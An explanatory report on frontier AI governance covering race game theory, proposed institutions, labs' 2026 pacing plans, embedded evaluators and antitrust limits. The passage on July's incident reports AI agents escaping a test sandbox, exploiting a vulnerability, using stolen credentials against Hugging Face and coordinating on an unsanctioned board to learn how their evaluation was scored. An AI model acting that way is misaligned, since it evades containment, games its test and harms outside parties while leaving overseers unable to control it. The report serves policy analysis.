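# International governance proposals for frontier AI: agreements among labs, national control, treaties and UN-led benefit sharing

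## Why governing frontier AI is a problem of coordination

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, build them. International governance of frontier AI covers the agreements, laws and institutions through which labs and states could decide together how fast these models advance, who may build them and who shares in the gains. Proposals range from a voluntary slowdown among a few American companies to a treaty that halts development altogether, and some would have the United Nations spread the benefits. Most assume that every developer would be better off if all took more care, but that each has a reason to press ahead alone. That diagnosis holds only under some conditions, and a remedy that suits one case can be useless in another.

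### Who builds frontier AI, and what a rule can act on

Training and running these models takes computing power, or compute, which analysts measure in arithmetic operations or specialised chips. The United States has taken 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. The five largest frontier developers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which all belong to American companies. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Even so, the Chinese lab Z.ai has a freely downloadable model that is only six or seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

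Two governments have direct authority over nearly all the frontier labs, and most other states have none. States without a lab still matter to any agreement, because export controls depend on customs enforcement in the countries that goods pass through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

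Rules can apply at several stages of a model's development. Governments can register chips or block their export, and inspectors can visit the large data centres that house them. A regulator could require approval for training runs above a set size. A training run is the long computation that turns data into a model. It produces the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. The last stage is public release, but the lab may have been using the model internally for months by then.

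Model weights are the hardest of these to secure because they are files and can be copied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rate the labs' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They also expect limits on data centres to become less effective over time, as better algorithms and chips let developers pass today's frontier with smaller facilities.

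### What could go wrong

Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best of them. The most serious worry is that people will lose control of AI. This could happen suddenly, if AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones seize power. It could also happen gradually, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list separately, as competing firms and states hand over one decision after another until people are no longer in control. Misuse is a risk even if people keep control. Someone with a capable model could design a chemical weapon or write malware, and the victims might live anywhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) therefore doubts that national regulation can protect even the country that adopts it.

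A race to build AGI could lead to war before anyone wins it, because a government that expects a rival's AGI to dominate it has a motive to attack while it still can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and leave them unsure who was ahead. If the race ends with a clear winner, power and wealth could be concentrated in very few hands, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) list the undermining of liberal democracy among the dangers of racing to superintelligence. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. For example, a single world project would end the race but leave one organisation in charge of the most powerful technology there is.

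### A race between two labs

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries using four quantities, and the same arithmetic applies to two labs. Each lab either develops carefully or races, which means going faster by spending less on safety. Exactly one lab reaches AGI and gets A, while the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the careful lab wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either lab races, both lose c, the damage they expect from a riskier AGI.

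Suppose that A = 10, B = 2, x = ¼ and c = 1. If both labs are careful, each expects 6, halfway between the payoffs for winning and losing. If one races while the other is careful, the racing lab expects ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 − 1 = 7, and the careful lab expects 3. If both race, neither gains an advantage and both bear the cost, so each expects 5. The table gives these payoffs, with Lab 1's first, and then three variations.

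| | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 1, with a fine of 4 and a 40% chance of detection | c = 1, and the winner pays the loser 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only Lab 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 1 | 5.4, 3 | 5.5, 4.5 |
| Only Lab 2 races | 3, 7 | 1, 5 | 3, 5.4 | 4.5, 5.5 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 3.4, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

In the first column, Lab 1 does better by racing whatever Lab 2 does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if Lab 2 doesn't race, and 5 instead of 3 if Lab 2 races. The same goes for Lab 2, so both race and get 5, when each would have got 6 if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the usual description of the race between labs, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, on a 2026 petition that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed. Promises do little to help, because each lab would want to break its promise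 even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

If the cost of racing rises to 3, racing against a careful rival brings 5, which is less than the 6 from caution, so a lab that trusts its rival has no reason to race. A lab that expects its rival to race should still race too, since racing then brings 3 and caution brings 1. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both labs are careful and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each believes about the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together and may each settle for a hare. The game changes from the previous one to a stag hunt when the cost of racing, c, exceeds (½ − x)(A − B), which is 2 with these numbers. Above that threshold, mutual caution is stable.

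Katzke and Futerman argue that the second game is the real one, because the assumption that makes superintelligence worth racing for, that it would give a decisive military advantage, also makes the race so dangerous. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make mutual restraint stable. The post is partly a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement near superintelligence would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. Both can be right, since restraint may be stable between parties who trust each other, but trust may be very hard to establish when a secret lead of a few months could be decisive.

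In the forum post's model, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back, and how much losing would hurt does not affect the crossover. Abraham and colleagues assume that somebody gets AGI in any case, and in their model the gap between winning and losing is half of the formula. This difference matters for policy because a slowdown preserves both the prize and the fear of coming second, while a halt removes them for as long as it lasts.

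Some players may see no dilemma. Under the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners do better than two who both stay safe, unless the maximum risk of disaster they can build up exceeds about 13%. Below that level, an agreement to stay safe would not benefit them, however much harm they do to outsiders.

The players are also unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which starts ahead, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are close, fear of being overtaken tends to make both race. When one has a clear lead, it may prefer to pause while the other races, since cutting corners is the trailing state's only chance of winning. This case is plausible because compute is so unevenly distributed. If the states consider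 catastrophe bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. This cannot happen in the table above, where one reckless lab does as much damage as two, so a lab whose rival is racing cannot reduce the damage by being careful.

### Detection, penalties and shared gains

An outside authority can change the dilemma in the first column of the table by fining labs that race. Suppose the fine is 4. If the authority catches one offender in four, the expected fine is 1, which cancels the gain from racing against a careful rival. If it catches more than that, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt, as in the third column. Once it catches more than half of all offenders, the expected fine exceeds 2, and caution is the better choice even against a lab that races. A heavier fine would have the same effect with fewer inspections, but somebody has to be able to collect it, which is a serious difficulty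 when the offender is a great power.

Sharing the gains reduces the advantage of winning. If the winner gives 3 of its 10 points to the loser, the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 2, and a lab no longer gains by racing against a careful rival. But if its rival races, a lab still does half a point better by racing too, so sharing alone doesn't remove the need for trust unless the split is even.

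Labs also make this choice repeatedly. In a second model, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive at random in some later round, with ordinary profits until then. Threatening to race forever after a single breach can then keep both players careful, provided that mutual caution earns more in the meantime than mutual racing and that AGI is probably some way off. As AGI gets closer, there is less time left to punish a breach, and the incentives return to those of the single round. The threat also has no effect if nobody notices the breach.

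Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm's capabilities get further ahead of it. Only racing is stable when risk is low, only pacing (deliberate slowing, with pauses when needed) is stable when risk is high, and both are stable in between. Faster safety research favours pacing, though it never quite removes racing as a stable outcome. Pacing gets harder if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes another result of poor monitoring, in which firms that would stop only if their rivals stopped fall into a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to quit.

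### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

The frontier has more than two labs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the danger changes with the number of teams and what they know about one another. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and reducing safety gives a team little advantage.

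Take teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this it runs an extra risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The two balance at s = μ/(en), so safety falls as teams multiply or come to dislike each other more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

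| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge does harm because weak teams learn that they must gamble and leaders learn how closely a rival is following. The body of the paper qualifies both findings. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. When enmity and μ are both low, full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. For two teams with both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

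An agreement among labs depends on each knowing whether the others are keeping it, so labs cannot keep everything secret from each other. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this out, because its teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, and they can detect cheating from a rival's capability. Unfortunately, much of the evidence that a rival is complying, such as the size of its training runs, also shows how close it is in the race.

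### Seven kinds of institution

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven models. (*International Institutions for Advanced AI* arranges a similar set of functions into four.)

| Model | What it does | Common precedent | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes shared facts about the technology and its risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Experts disagree more about AI, and companies hold the data |
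| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Gives states a forum in which to agree on a response | G7, G20, UN climate conferences | Broad membership yields weak, non-binding agreements |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules, sometimes by certifying countries | International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards lag behind the technology |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Bans, licenses, inspects, controls exports | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors cannot safeguard AI as they do nuclear material |
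| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warns of incidents and coordinates the reply | Financial Stability Board | The reply may come too late |
| International joint research | Pools talent and compute, in some versions as a monopoly | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Models may leak, and labs may lose safety staff |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Brings the technology to those without it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | It may spread dangerous capabilities |

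The governance models would change different parts of the race. A scientific panel can change what players believe about c, the cost of racing. Inspectors raise the chance of detection, benefit sharing narrows the gap between A and B, and a joint project reduces the number of teams. A particularly large share of the proposals concern enforcement, and many of these call for an "IAEA for AI". Enforcement has been discouragingly slow to develop in the past. States founded the IAEA in 1957 but did not give it its stronger inspection powers until 1997.

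The review deals with new international bodies, so it leaves out some of the most immediate options: agreements among companies, national laws that let a government block a model, and AGI projects run by one state.

### Five questions to ask of any proposal

Arrangements as different as a company pledge and a UN fund are hard to compare, but their drafters all have to answer the same five questions.

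1. Who decides? It may be company heads, one government, a vote of many states or a panel of experts. Those outside the room bear the risks too.
2. What does the arrangement limit or share? Limits can fall on chips, data centres, training runs, weights or release, and a limit on one may leave the others free. What parties share may be money, access to models or the means to build them.
3. How would anyone notice a breach? In the example above, everything between a one-in-four and a one-in-two chance of detection still depended on trust.
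4. What happens to a violator? A penalty has to outweigh the gain from racing, and someone must be both able and willing to impose it.
5. Who gains? An agreement that freezes the present order suits the leader, and a laggard will want something in return for signing.

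## The labs' plan to slow down together

A handful of companies could slow frontier AI without a treaty or a new agency if they all agreed to. In 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that they should. The companies have done much less than that, and Anthropic has taken most of the steps alone.

### From June to September

*When AI builds itself*, published in June by Anthropic's in-house institute, deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research behind their own more capable successors. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, reported that by May Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. They thought the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. They also expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers near the frontier verifiably did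 the same, much as a player in a stag hunt will cooperate if assured that the others will too.

Favaro and Clark thought a pause would require several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to check on the others. Someone would also have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who makes those judgments. In their view, training runs were far easier to hide than missile silos. They accepted that one lab could pause alone at any time, but thought this would mostly change which lab was in front.

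In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They found a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But their main aim, according to METR, seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

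Two details matter for any agreement to slow down. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so a lab may not know enough about what its own systems are doing to vouch for them to a rival. Several outside experts also told Nolan that the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Under a policy like this, the company both sets the threshold and decides whether it has been crossed.

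The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

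Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). The only conspicuous absence he found was xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios. That involvement makes the petition weaker evidence of alarm among OpenAI's staff, but better evidence of what the company would accept.

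Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity, complained that the signatories were playing down the danger. They wanted time to develop "security measures" and "strengthen oversight", but he thought neither would help against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording because it let people sign if they only wanted the tools to exist, whatever they thought about using them now.

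By September some officials wanted the labs to act without waiting for Washington. In a letter dated 4 September, they asked all frontier labs to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (New York State Assembly, 2026). Days later a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026).

### The September plan

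Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents (ones that don't behave as their developers intended) could do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

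He had seen little sense in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to doing psychology on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of study before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean improving models more slowly while continuing to train them.

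The plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the training that produces them.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law may forbid it.
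3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

According to Brewster's *'Dario is right'* (2026), Altman replied that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk's reply doesn't commit him to anything, but Altman called the first step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that Altman saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

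Only the first step binds anyone, and only through the companies' own promises. Anthropic committed to it unilaterally and has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Neither of the other steps yet obliges a lab to slow down. The labs have not yet agreed on a limit, but the order is still sensible because evaluators would have to be in place to detect a breach of one.

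### Five principles and a 14-day wait

After addressing the labs, Amodei (2026) turned to Congress on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five principles for a law that would apply to companies at or near the frontier.

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
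- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it.
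- **Pacing the frontier.** A company could not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies that comply to remain open to lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. The principles would also provide a party that could stop a violator, which the September plan lacked.

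Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a shorter wait of its own. It will keep any model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for the first 14 days after training, though staff can use it for safety and security work from the start. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, on top of dozens who moved earlier.

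These limits are a real burden on Anthropic, but it can end them whenever it likes. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. Investors were not alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Amodei adopted 14 days but recommends 60 to 90, a gap that BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes to competitive and investor pressure. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the gains in its Gemini models.

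### How much time the waits would buy

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) calculated that if it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days, less than three months. He found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

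Even 84 days is an upper limit, because it assumes that no progress happens during a wait. In reality the lab can carry on with its previous model. Suppose a new model lets research go *k* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *w* days, the lab does *w* days of research at the old speed, which the new model would have finished in *w/k* days. The delay is therefore *w*(1 − 1/*k*) for each generation. Over six generations, that gives the following totals in days:

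| Wait after each model | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | No progress during waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28 | 42 | 76 | 84 |
| 60 days | 120 | 180 | 324 | 360 |
| 90 days | 180 | 270 | 486 | 540 |

The lower values of *k* look more realistic for now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Several models contributed to that doubling, so one new generation probably produces a smaller speedup.

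Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached similar figures with a far more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. His median estimate is that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For these longer waits, he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. A lab could shorten the delay by improving its models in many small steps and arguing that no step made them "significantly" more capable.

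The table also shows that while AI gives research only a modest boost, most of the 14 days is not lost. If a new model could do research ten times as fast as the last, nearly all of that time would be lost. The rule therefore slows a lab little today but would slow it more as recursive self-improvement gets closer, which is when Amodei wants a slowdown.

Amodei calls the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's model estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic may be giving up a good part of its commercial lead for very little extra time before those capabilities arrive. It could still use the six weeks to protect its model weights better, which is worth doing however long the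 delay turns out to be.

Häggström argues that Anthropic should stop altogether. He compares its plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop the car. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because he thinks it can be safe. If the other labs are about as careful as Anthropic, a unilateral stop would do the world little harm and would be a very strong warning, but if they are much more reckless, it would give them the lead. The dispute depends partly on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, which Anthropic is badly placed to judge.

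Lifland's main objection is that no slowdown within one country can be long enough. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but in November, according to Parekh, he wrote that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The 90-day waits in the first column of the table would already use up six months. To get the rest of the extra year or two, either China would have to slow down too or the lead would have to grow.

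Amodei is counting on both, through talks with China and tighter controls on chip exports. Lifland would rather pause AI research immediately, to signal seriousness to China, and then try to negotiate an international deal. His case looks stronger if alignment will take many years. If it will take only one or two, export controls and a domestic speed limit might just be enough, but nobody can yet say with confidence how long it will take.

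### Evaluators inside the labs

Nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it keeps to its 14 days, but embedded evaluators could. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR publishes its own risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them, although it can require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic's stated policy is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

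OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. METR is now embedded in both leading labs. This would be useful if the labs ever agreed on a joint limit, because METR could apply the same test to both, but much would then depend on one small nonprofit.

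METR's report of 5 November on the pace of research at Anthropic is an early result of such access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's central estimate was that the pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

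Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. A similar arrangement might be enough for a pacing agreement. An inspector who sees everything could tell a lab's rivals whether it had kept its word without revealing its secrets or how advanced its research was. For example, the inspector could answer yes or no when asked whether Anthropic used the new model for capabilities research in the first 14 days.

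Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the inspector would stay honest. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf answers that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose severe fines, and that such monitoring doesn't work without that threat. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He predicts that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's employees for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job like theirs. He also points out that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei made them and was not worried enough to delay its public share offering.

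METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report, only free use of the company's models, which answers the concern about an auditor depending on its client's fees. But Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably end its access, and the concern about higher salaries remains. Amodei comes close to conceding the point about banks in his second essay, where he now wants the law to compel every frontier company to admit evaluators. Karpf had already objected to laws that require every company to do what Anthropic does anyway. Both agree that someone must be able to compel the labs, but Karpf doesn't want the labs to write the rules.

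### Earlier promises among rivals

OpenAI made a much more radical promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. In the race models, this would remove one team, and the remaining team would no longer have to cut corners to stay ahead of it.

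The weakness of the charter's commitment is that OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and close to building AGI. The charter seems to have been written for a situation in which one project is clearly ahead, but the leading American labs are only months apart and each can believe that it will win. OpenAI competes with Anthropic as hard as ever. The charter also left the terms of any assistance to case-by-case agreements, so even a willing OpenAI would have to negotiate something like a merger when competition was most intense.

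The Frontier Model Forum has lasted better because it requires less of its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members compare safety practices and fund research, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Each member benefits from learning about threats the others find, and none has to slow down, so they have little reason to cheat. The forum shows that rivals can exchange sensitive safety information, which a pacing agreement would require, but it hasn't tested whether they would give up an advantage.

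Scientists held off on some genetic experiments in 1974. They had just learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, and some feared this could create a dangerous microbe. That July a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

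The moratorium appears to have held until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced it with recommendations that called for stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

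The Asilomar moratorium held partly because biologists had to give up only two kinds of experiment for some months, and they knew they could argue for ending it at a coming meeting. The pioneers of the technique worked in a few university laboratories, and many depended on the same public funder, which could withdraw their grants. Breaking the moratorium would also have been fairly pointless, because scientists earn credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publication would have exposed the breach. A scientist who came second lost priority on a paper, which is painful but not usually worth risking a career to avoid.

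Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions. The labs are few, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is as narrow as anything Berg asked for, which may explain why the company could adopt it alone. But labs earn their money by selling models, and buyers needn't know how a lab made them, so a breach could stay hidden indefinitely. The labs' funds come from investors who expect them to win, and no single funder can cut off all of them. The labs also have no meeting scheduled, as the biologists had at Asilomar, to decide together what would make it safe to go faster. Containment, which gave the biologists a way to resume their work, failed at OpenAI in July.

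The biologists soon faced commercial pressure too. Genentech, the first company built on the new technique, started in 1976. Early the next year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that, for later technologies, scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field it is too late.

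## Whether competing labs may lawfully agree to slow down

Antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, as labs would in a joint slowdown. American law lets any lab slow down alone and gives labs considerable room to cooperate on safety. An agreement among labs to limit training is much harder to defend, and the features that would make it effective would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

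### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff must first prove an agreement. Anthropic's 14-day wait raises no Section 1 problem because Anthropic adopted it on its own. Rivals may also copy one another if each decides independently.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can respond by showing that it also benefits competition, such as by producing a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. These cases are slow and costly, but defendants usually win them.

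A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means a court considers only whether the parties made the agreement, not why. Price fixing is the standard example, and the Justice Department can prosecute it as a crime. Agreements to limit output are also illegal per se. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that when labs agree to pause together, rivals are agreeing to hold back their products, which a court could easily call an output limit.

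The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that agreements among competitors to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. It applied the rule of reason to the NCAA because college football can't exist unless the teams agree on some things, but it still struck down the limit on televised games. The labs could argue that frontier AI is also exceptional, but even if a court agreed, they might only get a longer trial, which they could still lose.

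Labs that agreed to slow down would also struggle to use safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under that ruling, a lab can't defend a pact by arguing that competition in AI is too dangerous. It might do better to argue that customers want safe models but can't test them, so a common standard gives them a better product. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers, but labs can't count on that.

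Antitrust law also protects competition over the pace of innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to install them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. They were accused of delaying a safety technology, whereas AI labs would be slowing down for the sake of safety, but in both cases rivals agree that none of them will go first.

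### Incident reports, a common test and a training cap

If OpenAI had told its rivals in July exactly how its agents escaped, the disclosure would probably have been lawful, because no lab would have given up any freedom to build or sell, and every lab would have learned how to prevent the next escape. But if the report had also mentioned release dates or the size of the next training run, rivals could have used those details to align their plans, so a careful lab would remove them.

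Congress has protected this kind of exchange before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. In an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead saw some merit in the argument that the act already covers certain safety research, but he still wanted Congress to add AI explicitly. The act was originally due to expire in September 2025, so labs would also depend on Congress renewing it.

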